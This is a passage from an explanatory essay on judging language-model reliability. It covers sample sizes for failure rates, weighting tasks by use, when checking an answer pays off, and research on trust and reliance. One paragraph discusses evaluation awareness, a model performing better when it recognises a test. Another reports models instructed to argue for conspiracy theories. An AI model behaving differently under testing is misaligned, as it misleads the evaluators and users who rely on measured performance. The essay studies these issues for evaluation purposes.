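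Nobody can calculate a joint rate, the share of answers that pass every criterion, from separate leaderboards, because each uses its own questions. Nor can anyone calculate it from Bolton and colleagues' results, because each criterion had its own tasks. To measure it, a tester has to apply every criterion to the same set of answers and record the results question by question. The pharmacologist would need one spreadsheet with a row for each paper, a column for each criterion and a final column marked "pass" only if all the others are.

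### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose she tests the model on 20 papers and finds no failures. The model might be nearly perfect, or she might have been lucky. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 10% failure rate would still have about a 12% chance of handling all 20 papers without a failure.

The usual way to set a limit is to find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

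(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
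| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The bound means that a run with no failures would be unlikely if the failure rate were 1% or more. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. If failures occur during the test, more trials are needed to support "under 1%". The bound is about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two, which requires roughly 475 and 630 trials respectively.

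By this measure, many well-known tests are too small to support strong claims about reliability, however well a model does. An agent that passed all 11 of Epoch's October tasks would have shown only that its failure rate on such work is below about 24%. GDPx has about 19 tasks per field on average, and a perfect score on 19 tasks would show only that the failure rate is below 15%. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that agents acting alone where a lot is at stake need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. Showing that would take 3,000 trials without a failure for the lower rate and 300,000 for the higher one.

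Several common shortcuts make the evidence weaker than the number of trials suggests. Ten questions about each of 30 papers are not 300 independent trials, because one badly scanned paper can spoil all ten of its answers. Keeping the best of several prompts also weakens the evidence. If five prompts each have a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 22% chance that at least one of them gets through 300 papers without a failure. If a model judge detects only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 300 clean verdicts support no more than "under 2%". Trials run before a model update measure a product that she no longer uses.

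The pharmacologist has only 100 papers, so she cannot establish a failure rate below 1% even by reading them all, which would also make the model unnecessary. Testing on this scale makes sense for a company that will process 50,000 papers with one fixed set-up. For a small project, checking the answers that matter usually takes less work.

### Questions like the ones in use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of future use. Software engineers describe this use with an "operational profile", which gives the probability of each kind of input. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define reliability as engineers do, as the probability of working without failure, and apply it to a stated number of future tasks under a given profile.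 That probability falls as the number of tasks grows. A model that fails on 1% of papers has a 99% chance of handling the next one correctly, but only a 37% chance of handling 100 without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The profile enters as a set of weights. Suppose a model has these failure rates on three kinds of task:

| Task | Failure rate | Share of the benchmark | Share of the pharmacologist's work |
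|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question about an abstract | 1% | 80% | 20% |
| Dose from a full paper | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| List of every liver finding in a file | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **3%** | **14%** |

The bottom row is the sum of each failure rate multiplied by its share. The model is the same in both columns, but it fails almost five times as often for the pharmacologist because a larger share of her requests are for tasks it does badly.

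Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues group tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and divide those into subdomains, such as Python and C++ within coding. Their method treats domains as independent but uses evidence from one subdomain to inform the estimate for another in the same domain, since a language model that writes good Python probably writes decent C++. This helps when a tester has many trials of one task and few of a similar one.

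They also allow for disagreement about what to believe before the tests begin. Ordinary Bayesian statistics combines the data with one starting belief, called a prior, and critics can always object to the choice. The researchers instead use a range of priors and report the range of results. In a simplified version with a single task, an optimist might start as if she had already seen one failure in 100 trials, and a pessimist as if he had seen two in 10. After 20 clean trials, their expected failure rates are still far apart, at 0.8% (1/120) for the optimist and 6.7% (2/30) for the pessimist. After 300 clean trials, they expect 0.25% and 0.65%.

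These ranges reflect uncertainty about the starting beliefs and the data, but not about the mix of tasks, which the calculation treats as fixed. A user who does not know her own mix therefore needs to try several. If the pharmacologist thinks that lists of liver findings could make up 20% to 50% of her work, with doses fixed at 40%, her overall failure rate lies between about 8% and 17%. She could narrow that range by logging her requests for a week. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe OpenAI's data on how groups of people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive source of this kind, but figures for millions of users are a poor guide to one department's work.

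The researchers say that benchmarks are useful for comparing and ranking models but cannot support claims about reliability. Their own experiments use benchmark datasets, however, so the weights correct only part of the problem. Giving more weight to questions about full papers does not make the benchmark's papers resemble the pharmacologist's. The method also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session and does not affect the next. The researchers say that agents with memory or tools, whose early mistakes carry over into later steps, need a different kind of model.

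Even a well-chosen set of questions can fail to represent ordinary use if the model behaves differently in tests. The overview of the GPT-6.2 system card, as Mowshowitz relays it, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its output more often indicated it had recognized a test. If such a model takes more care when it recognizes a test, good test results will overstate how well it does in ordinary work. A user can reduce this risk by testing it on real requests, with the usual file names, clutter and hurried wording, and grading the answers afterwards.

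### When checking pays

An error rate alone is not enough to decide whether to check an answer. Let e be the error rate, c the share of errors that a check catches, L the loss from an error that gets through, and K the cost of one check.

Without a check, the expected loss per answer is e × L.

With a check, the user pays K and still bears the loss from errors the check misses, so the expected cost is K + e × (1 − c) × L.

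Checking is cheaper when the second figure is smaller than the first, and this simplifies to:

e × c × L > K

In words, a check pays when the error rate times the share of errors caught times the loss per error exceeds the cost of checking. Here is the rule for two uses, with invented but plausible figures:

| | Notes of a routine meeting | Dose in a drug safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 2% |
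| Share of errors caught (c) | 80% | 90% |
| Loss per error (L) | $10 | $5,000 |
| Cost of a check (K) | $1.50 | $5 |
| Expected saving from a check (e × c × L) | $0.40 | $90 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |
| Error rate at which checking breaks even | 19% | 0.11% |

The doses are the answers to check, even though the model is more accurate on them than on the meeting notes. To stop checking the doses, the pharmacologist would need evidence that the error rate is below 0.11%, which by the rule of three takes about 2,700 trials without an error. Relying on the meeting notes unchecked requires almost no evidence, because checking them would not be worthwhile unless nearly one note in five was wrong.

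She can also compare using the model with finding the dose herself. An unchecked dose from the model costs her $100 in expected losses, while a checked one costs $15, with $5 for the check and $10 for the errors it misses. Suppose finding a dose herself takes $15 of her time and she gets 0.5% of them wrong, which adds $25. Working by hand then costs $40, so the best choice is to use the model and check every dose. If the check caught only half of the errors, a checked dose would cost $55 and she would do better without the model. The choice can therefore depend on c, which is often the figure people know least about.

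The rule also applies to omissions. Of the 85 papers marked "no", 8 were misses, an error rate of 9.4%. If it costs $30 to read each paper and reading catches 95% of the misses, reading is worthwhile whenever a miss costs more than about $340. A miss in a drug safety review surely costs more than that, so she would have to read all 85.

The model's stated confidence could change this if it separates good answers from bad ones, because she could then apply the rule to each group instead of to the average. Suppose that 15 of the 85 "no" answers have low confidence and include seven of the eight misses. The error rate is then 47% for those 15 and 1.4% for the other 70. Reading the 15 papers is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about $70, but reading the other 70 is worthwhile only if it costs more than about $2,200. She would therefore read only the 15 if a miss costs $1,000, but would still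 read all 85 if it costs $5,000.

Expected loss is a good guide when mistakes are frequent and bearable, but a poor one when a single error could kill a patient or bankrupt a firm, because no number of small gains would make up for it. The error rate is also an estimate, so after 20 trials without an error, a cautious user would calculate expected loss with the upper bound of 14% rather than the observed rate of zero.

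### Who sets the thresholds

In most uses, whoever deploys the model decides what error rate is acceptable, often without writing it down. Epoch, which is unusually explicit, has an employee standard that requires meeting every item on the rubric. But it already uses AI to make some of its charts, because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one in a single try "most of the time". That lower threshold is reasonable if a bad chart is easy to recognise and redo.

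Developers set thresholds for how much harm a model's abilities could do. OpenAI, for instance, determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to the system card, quoted by Mowshowitz. Reaching this threshold triggers safeguards, but the threshold doesn't set an acceptable error rate, such as how often a model may misread a dose in a hospital. Under the voluntary NIST framework, organisations decide for themselves what level of accuracy is acceptable.

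Older safety-critical industries have gone further. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that standards use the probability of failure on demand for systems that act only when called on, such as the protection systems of nuclear power stations. Engineers can say exactly what counts as a failure of a protection system because it has one narrow job, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such specification until somebody chooses a use for it.

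The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes accuracy and robustness legal requirements only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance on all three throughout the system's life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy levels and how they measured them. The article sets no minimum percentage and leaves the details largely to technical standards and to benchmarks that the European Commission is supposed to encourage.

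The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for the uses it lists, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively, because the supporting standards were not ready. A buyer should therefore check which date applies to a supplier before assuming that the law already guarantees the supplier's declared accuracy.

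The pharmacologist's literature table would probably fall outside the high-risk class, so she sets the threshold herself. A hospital that buys a high-risk system will at least receive a declared accuracy figure. If the instructions state 97%, the hospital still has to find out which cases the provider tested, how many there were, and whether they resemble its own patients.

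## What makes people trust an answer

Someone reading a chatbot's reply usually has only the reply to judge by, with no accuracy figure. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new problem. The pharmacologist knows from experience which of her colleagues are careful, but she can't judge a model's reliability from its fluent prose.

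### Measuring trust

Researchers mostly measure trust in one of three ways, which could give different results for the same person on the same afternoon. The pharmacologist might say in a survey that she does not trust AI, rate a summary 6 out of 7 for credibility, and put the chance that the dose it gives is right at 90%.

| Measure | Typical question | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| General questionnaire | How willing are you to trust AI? | Which task the person has in mind, and whether they believe a particular answer |
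| Credibility rating | How credible is this answer, from 1 to 7? | Whether the score is too high, since a 6 does not correspond to any error rate |
| Probability estimate | How likely is it that this answer is right? | Whether the person would have had any doubts if nobody had asked |

One person may answer a general questionnaire about trust while thinking of recipes, and another while thinking of cancer treatment. Their replies can also reflect worries about privacy or jobs, which have nothing to do with whether the model's answers are right.

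Only the probability estimate can be compared directly with accuracy. If someone gives each of 100 answers a 90% chance of being right and 70 are right, their trust is 20 points too high. But asking for the estimate may change the trust it is meant to measure. For Nguyen, trusting something means having stopped asking whether it will fail, and a researcher who asks for a probability makes the person consider that again.

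The review *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept and act on a chatbot's output without checking it independently. It also cites a warning that studies of AI-assisted decisions often measure trust in ways that don't fit their own definitions. Many record whether people accepted an answer without checking it, which is reliance.

### What readers infer from an explanation

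*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares trust with accuracy, using the confidence a model computes internally and the confidence people take from its text. The 301 participants lived in the United States, and most had no special knowledge of the subjects covered.

1. **Read off the model's confidence.** GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers took the probability each model gave to its chosen letter. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then asked it whether its answer was true or false, and took the probability of "true".
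2. **Select questions across the range.** They picked 350 multiple-choice questions for each model and 336 trivia questions, so that the set included answers the model was sure of and answers it was not.
3. **Generate an explanation.** The model explained its answer in ordinary prose.
4. **Ask people.** Each participant read 40 questions with the model's explanations, without seeing any probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

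In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations that the models had written without any instructions about tone. They generally thought the models more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. These are the discrimination scores, where 0.5 is chance:

| | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
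| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it never reached the reader. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the printed formula gives no credit when a right and a wrong answer receive equal confidence. People often choose round confidence ratings, which creates many ties and would lower their scores if the software followed that formula.

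Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. With GPT-3.5, their discrimination was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and both groups' estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average. But these were members of the public assessing their own knowledge, and an actual expert, such as a pharmacologist reading about liver enzymes, might do much better.

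The overestimates are also partly due to the choice of questions. Because the researchers needed many doubtful answers, the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the selected questions. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it for that reason alone. Today's models would get far more of these questions right, so the same estimates could be too low. An average estimate of 80% would be 25 points too high for a model that is right 55% of the time and 15 points too low for one that is right 95% of the time. The choice of questions affects the discrimination scores less, because a reader who expects too much of every answer can still rank the good ones above the bad ones.

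### Length and stated doubt

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated certainty (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest explanations gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words.

Readers understood the expressions of doubt. With all three models, "I am not sure" produced lower estimates than "I am somewhat sure", which produced lower estimates than "I am sure". But people also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. The added length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. Both scores are slightly below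 those in the first experiment, perhaps because the researchers assigned these phrases without regard to the model's real confidence, so "I am sure" often introduced a guess.

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They reanalyzed the second experiment, keeping only the estimates for which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, readers' estimates came closer to the true accuracy than in the first experiment, and their discrimination improved for all three models.

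This is a simulation, and people might behave differently with a product whose wording always matched its confidence. They might learn that the hedges are informative and rely on them more, or they might stop noticing them after the first week.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after reading the model's. Matching the wording improved their judgement but did not make these answers more accurate. They could tell that the model's answer was doubtful but did not know the right one. The pharmacologist, however, has the papers, so if the model hedges on seven doses, she can open those seven papers first.

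A hedge can only be as good as the confidence behind it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts discrimination at 0.70 to 0.85 for models on realistic factual questions, across several methods and studies. In its example, a model with well-calibrated confidence that got 25% of its answers wrong would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. If the model hedged on those answers instead, fewer than 40 of 100 doses would come without a hedge, and about two of those would be wrong. Of the 60 or so with a hedge, at least 38 would be right. The pharmacologist would not have to check the doses without a hedge, but she would also learn that "I am not sure" usually comes before a correct dose, and might start to ignore it.

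It is unclear why a model's prose sounds more confident than its probabilities warrant. Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons but tested neither. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may reward text that is more convincing than it should be. Alternatively, once the text contains an answer, the most likely continuation may be an argument for it.

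### A conversational manner

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatbot's manner makes people believe false claims. They told 477 participants that they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a list and received misinformation. One reply suggested that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy at treating cancer.

The experiment had eight groups of about 60 people. Each group used an assistant that was either highly conversational or much less so, with one of four arrangements for checking the answer: none, a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a button people had to click before continuing, or a button they could choose to click.

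People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar trace this to the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational reply makes readers less likely to think of this, so they are somewhat less cautious.

The warning icon alone did not restore that caution. According to the university's account (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*), trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check, and nearly half clicked when given the choice. Those people may have been suspicious already, so we can't attribute all of their lower trust to the tool. The compulsory button is the better test because everyone had to check, sceptical or not.

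Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results cannot show whether checking made people more discerning or just more suspicious. A button that cast doubt on everything would have looked equally successful. The results also cannot show whether the conversational manner makes true answers more believable. If it does, its overall effect depends on how often the assistant is right. An experiment with both true and false answers could settle this by comparing how much credibility each kind gains or loses. The participants also chose from a list and had no stake in the reply, unlike a patient deciding about chemotherapy.

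Other work suggests that a friendly manner is too broad a category. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to fall for its errors. An assistant can be polite without being chatty, so the two results need not conflict. But a developer could not use either one to predict what a change of tone would do in a different product.

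The evidence that ease of reading increases trust is older. Jaidka and Cai cite experiments in which people judged statements more truthful in a legible font than in a harder one, and sayings more accurate when they rhymed. They also describe an experiment on political information in the United States and India, in which participants who used a chatbot reported greater confidence and larger gains in knowledge than those who read a static list of results. Yet the participants whose chatbot ran on GPT-4o became worse at recognising misinformation, even though a survey of how much they had learned would have suggested they had improved.

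Confidence can also put people off. Aalborg University describes a study of 24 people in which confident wording made a chatbot seem more competent, and participants more often chose it as their main source. But some lost trust when the chatbot was very assertive and could not support its claims. The study is too small to show how common this reaction is, but it suggests that "sound more confident" is bad advice even for a company that only wants to be trusted.

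### The reader's own views

Whether people trust an answer may depend more on who they are than on how it is written. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate and then rated the credibility of its responses. The ratings depended mainly on differences between participants. Younger participants gave higher ratings, as did those who were familiar with ChatGPT, paid attention to climate change or accepted the scientific consensus. Responses with a more positive tone and richer content also received higher ratings, but these features explained less of the variation.

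Wang's finding does not refute the experiments on style. Everyone in the study used the same chatbot, whose responses probably varied much less than two deliberately contrasting versions would. Tone was also not randomly assigned, so people who already trusted ChatGPT may have asked questions that drew more positive responses. But the finding does mean that changing a chatbot's style may have little effect on the trust of people with firm views on the subject.

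*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It changed average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and afterwards reported greater trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. This may be because people prefer a partner who builds on an idea they find plausible to one who argues against it, though the ratings alone cannot establish that.

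These models were following instructions to mislead, which is different from ordinary hallucination. Some findings were encouraging. Large changes in belief were more common after arguments against a conspiracy than after arguments for one, later corrections reversed the effects of the misleading arguments, and an instruction to use only accurate information made those arguments much less effective. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. But people gave the misleading chatbots higher trust ratings, so a company that released whichever version of a chatbot users trusted more could release the less truthful one.

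### Distrust in general, belief in particular

Surveys suggest that the public is already wary. According to Jaidka and Cai, unreliability was the most cited concern about AI in a study by the AI company Anthropic of over 81,000 people in 159 countries. The same respondents valued AI's help in making decisions. In another survey, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, two thirds reported using AI regularly and less than half were willing to trust it. At least a sixth of those respondents must therefore have used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

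Some researchers call this a paradox. Jaidka and Cai think calling it a paradox confuses trust with reliance, and that heavy use reflects convenience more than confidence. They also point out that people depend on many things they cannot check, such as medicines and aircraft. But regulators and auditors vouch for medicines, while the signs that make a chatbot's answer look sound come from the chatbot itself.

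People can distrust AI-generated information in general and still be influenced by a particular piece of it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two studies in which a total of 1,223 participants read a misleading article written by AI. The article influenced their reasoning whether they were told that its source was a human or an AI. Some participants first read a warning designed to discredit AI as a source, which lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the article's specific claims did reduce its influence, but only the warning and the correction together removed it completely.

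This makes sense because a warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every sentence, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one more than another. Meanwhile, the article gives them reasons to believe its claims. Unlike the warning, a correction shows readers which claim is wrong.

The resulting beliefs are inconsistent, however. Suppose the pharmacologist thinks that one in five of the model's answers is wrong. Her confidence in individual answers should then average 80%. But she reads them one at a time, each looks sound, and she gives each a 95% chance of being right. Over 100 answers, her general belief implies 20 errors, while her individual estimates imply only five. She can honestly say in a survey that AI is unreliable and still copy every dose into her table.

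Whether people say they trust AI in general is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will believe a particular error. It may better predict whether they will use a chatbot at all, but even this link is weak, since some regular users are unwilling to trust AI.

### What one conversation can reveal

People judge by tone and length partly because most of the properties in the earlier tests do not show up in a single conversation.

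| Property | What the user sees | How the user could find out more |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase robustness | One answer to one wording | Ask again in different words, in a new conversation |
| Consistency | One run | Repeat the identical request |
| Document recall | The findings in the summary, but no sign of those left out | Try a document whose findings they have already listed |
| Hallucination | The statement, but not whether it is false | Compare it with the source |
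| Abstention | A refusal, but not whether it was necessary | Look for the answer in the source |
| Calibration | Stated confidence, if there is any | Compare it with results over many answers |
| Fluency, speed and courtesy | Everything | |

A user can immediately and fully judge only the qualities in the last row, and none of them is good evidence that an answer is correct. Someone who asks each question once won't see the variation that appeared in the paraphrase tests.

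Web search used to give people slightly more evidence for judging what they found. Jaidka and Cai note that a badly framed query in a search engine returns visibly poor results, and the user tries again. A chatbot given a badly framed question still produces one fluent answer, with few signs that the framing was the problem.

Long experience with a model is a limited guide to its reliability, because users learn only from the errors they notice. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and a pharmacologist notices one error in five. After 50 answers, the model has made five errors and she has noticed one, so her experience suggests an error rate of 2%. Another 500 answers would make her more certain of the same wrong figure. Thoroughly checking even a small sample of answers would avoid this problem.

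Refusals distort the user's impression in the opposite direction, because she sees every refusal but doesn't notice a well-written, made-up answer. A model that declines when it should may therefore seem less capable to her than one that guesses, much as it does on a benchmark that gives no credit for declining. If developers then train on users' preferences, they could reward guessing again, as such benchmarks already do.

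### Trusting too little

Most of these experiments tested whether people trust answers too much. Several could not have detected people trusting too little, because every answer they used was false. There is still some evidence of undertrust.

In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%. Overruling the model therefore lowered their overall accuracy by only about one percentage point (18% of responses × 6 points). These participants had no specialist knowledge, and their choices on these questions were not much better than guesses. But the models were wrong about half the time. Overruling a more accurate model without good reason would do more harm, because it would more often replace a right answer.

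Wang's results suggest another kind of undertrust. People less inclined to accept the scientific consensus on climate change found ChatGPT less credible. Where ChatGPT reported that consensus correctly, these readers were too sceptical, and better test scores for the model would be unlikely to change their minds. In the conspiracy experiments, participants who heard accurate arguments ended up trusting AI less than those who were misled, which may be another example.

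Jaidka and Cai describe users who give up on chatbots altogether and may reject even accurate answers. They consider this reasonable self-protection for somebody who cannot verify anything, but say it can cut people off from useful help. Distrust also wastes effort when somebody checks every note from a routine meeting for errors too minor to justify the checking.

A person can both overtrust and undertrust a model, even over a single answer. In the Wisedocs test on medical records, the best models almost never contradicted the record but often gave incomplete answers. A pharmacologist who has read a lot about hallucination might check a summary from one of these models line by line for invented findings, which are rare, and then trust it as a full account of the file despite the greater risk that it left something out.

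## What people do with the answers

A pharmacologist may look up a dose suggested by a model even if she believes it, or copy one she doubts because she is in a hurry. To learn how people rely on a model, researchers have to record what users do with its answers, separately for right and wrong ones.

### Four outcomes

Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts a model's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Suppose the pharmacologist gets 1,000 doses from her model over a year:

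| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the dose | 810 | 40 |
| She rejects the dose | 90 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

Overreliance = 40 / 100 = 40%

Underreliance, or rejecting right answers, = 90 / 900 = 10%

Each rate is a percentage of its own column's total. Dividing both by 1,000 would give 4% and 9%, which hides that she misses two errors in every five. Her overall acceptance rate of 85% is no better a measure, because someone who accepted 85% of the doses at random would have the same rate but would let through 85 wrong ones.

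Now suppose a new model gets 970 doses right and 30 wrong. After some months without trouble, she checks less and catches only six of the 30. Her table now contains 24 wrong doses instead of 40, but her overreliance has doubled from 40% to 80%. The lapse does limited harm here, since she would have let through only 30 even without checking. But a study that reported only the accuracy of the finished table would not show the change in her behaviour.

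### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared what models could do alone with what people achieved by using them in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine*. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios, choose among five courses of action from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

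| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

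The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the groups with a model. Across the study, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The control group was better at naming conditions. Its odds of success were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies a success rate of no more than about 48%.

Information about the conditions was lost at two stages. On average, about 26 percentage points were lost between the model working alone and the model in conversation, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

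The first loss came partly from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

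The second loss is harder to blame on either the models or the participants. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Each correct suggestion they dropped would count as underreliance in a two-by-two table, but they may have dropped it because they had no way to tell which suggestion fitted, rather than because they distrusted the model.

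Ordinary tests did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

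The figures come from conversations held between August and October 2024, with models that developers have since replaced. Participants earned £2.25 for acting out a case, so they lacked a real patient's motive and could not notice a symptom that the text left out. They succeeded if they named a single relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so the scoring favoured those who listed more. Bean and colleagues think newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A model that asked about missing symptoms could reduce the first loss, and one that ranked its suggestions and explained how to tell them apart might reduce the second.

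### Doubting, checking and acting

A person who reads a false answer can still stop before acting on it. A 2026 review article in *Current Opinion in Psychology* separates three things that researchers often confuse in studies of hallucinated advice. Skepticism is recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking, verification is consulting another source, and reliance is using the answer in a decision. The article covers existing research on consumers and other users of AI advisers. According to Analysis Group (2026), an economic consulting firm, it was written by Laura O'Laughlin, a principal at the firm; Simon Blanchard, an academic affiliate of the firm; and Professor Aaron Garvey.

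The distinction matters because a remedy can work at one stage and fail at the next. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent and promised it would not happen again. A judge noted that he then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". He had good reason to be skeptical, and lawyers routinely look up cases, but he evidently did not check these.

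People, like models, can decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants faced difficult questions and could always choose not to respond. The questions were chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. When AI was available, almost nobody declined, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. Participants with AI answered correctly about a third as often as those without it, and were nearly twice as confident.

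Paying participants for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped somewhat. They sought and followed the advice less, were right more often and declined to answer more often, though they still declined far less often than people without AI. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments cannot show whether the payments made people better at judging it or made them use AI less whether or not it was right. Using only wrong advice also exaggerates how much accuracy ordinary users would lose, because a model that is usually right would often turn "I don't know" into a right answer. The finding that people became less willing to decline is more general.

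### Doctors with a fallible model

Experts should be better able to reject bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. They answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. CORA is a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and is built on the open model Llama 4 Scout. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

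Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. To measure reliance, Chanda and colleagues looked at the decisions where either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first:

| | CORA right, physician wrong at first | CORA wrong, physician right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Physician ended with the right answer | 110 | 31 |
| Physician ended with a wrong answer | 61 | 17 |
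| Total | 171 | 48 |

Underreliance was 61/171, or 36%, and overreliance was 17/48, or 35%. These rates are not comparable to the pharmacologist's because they leave out the many questions on which the physician and the model agreed from the start.

The published counts also imply that CORA was right on 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored about five points higher by accepting all its answers. Of their 128 final wrong answers, 67 were on questions that CORA had answered correctly, so in this study too little reliance led to slightly more wrong answers than too much. Physicians still have reason to judge each answer themselves. They did not know CORA's accuracy in advance, and accepting everything would have lost the 31 right answers they kept despite its wrong advice. An exam score also counts every mistake equally, although abandoning a correct cancer diagnosis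 does more harm than missing the best cream for a rash.

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may not be due to CORA, because the study had no group that got a second look at each question without it. They warn more broadly that a system can raise average accuracy while making its remaining errors harder to catch. They recommend reporting results separately for cases where the system is wrong, and cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, over 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure.

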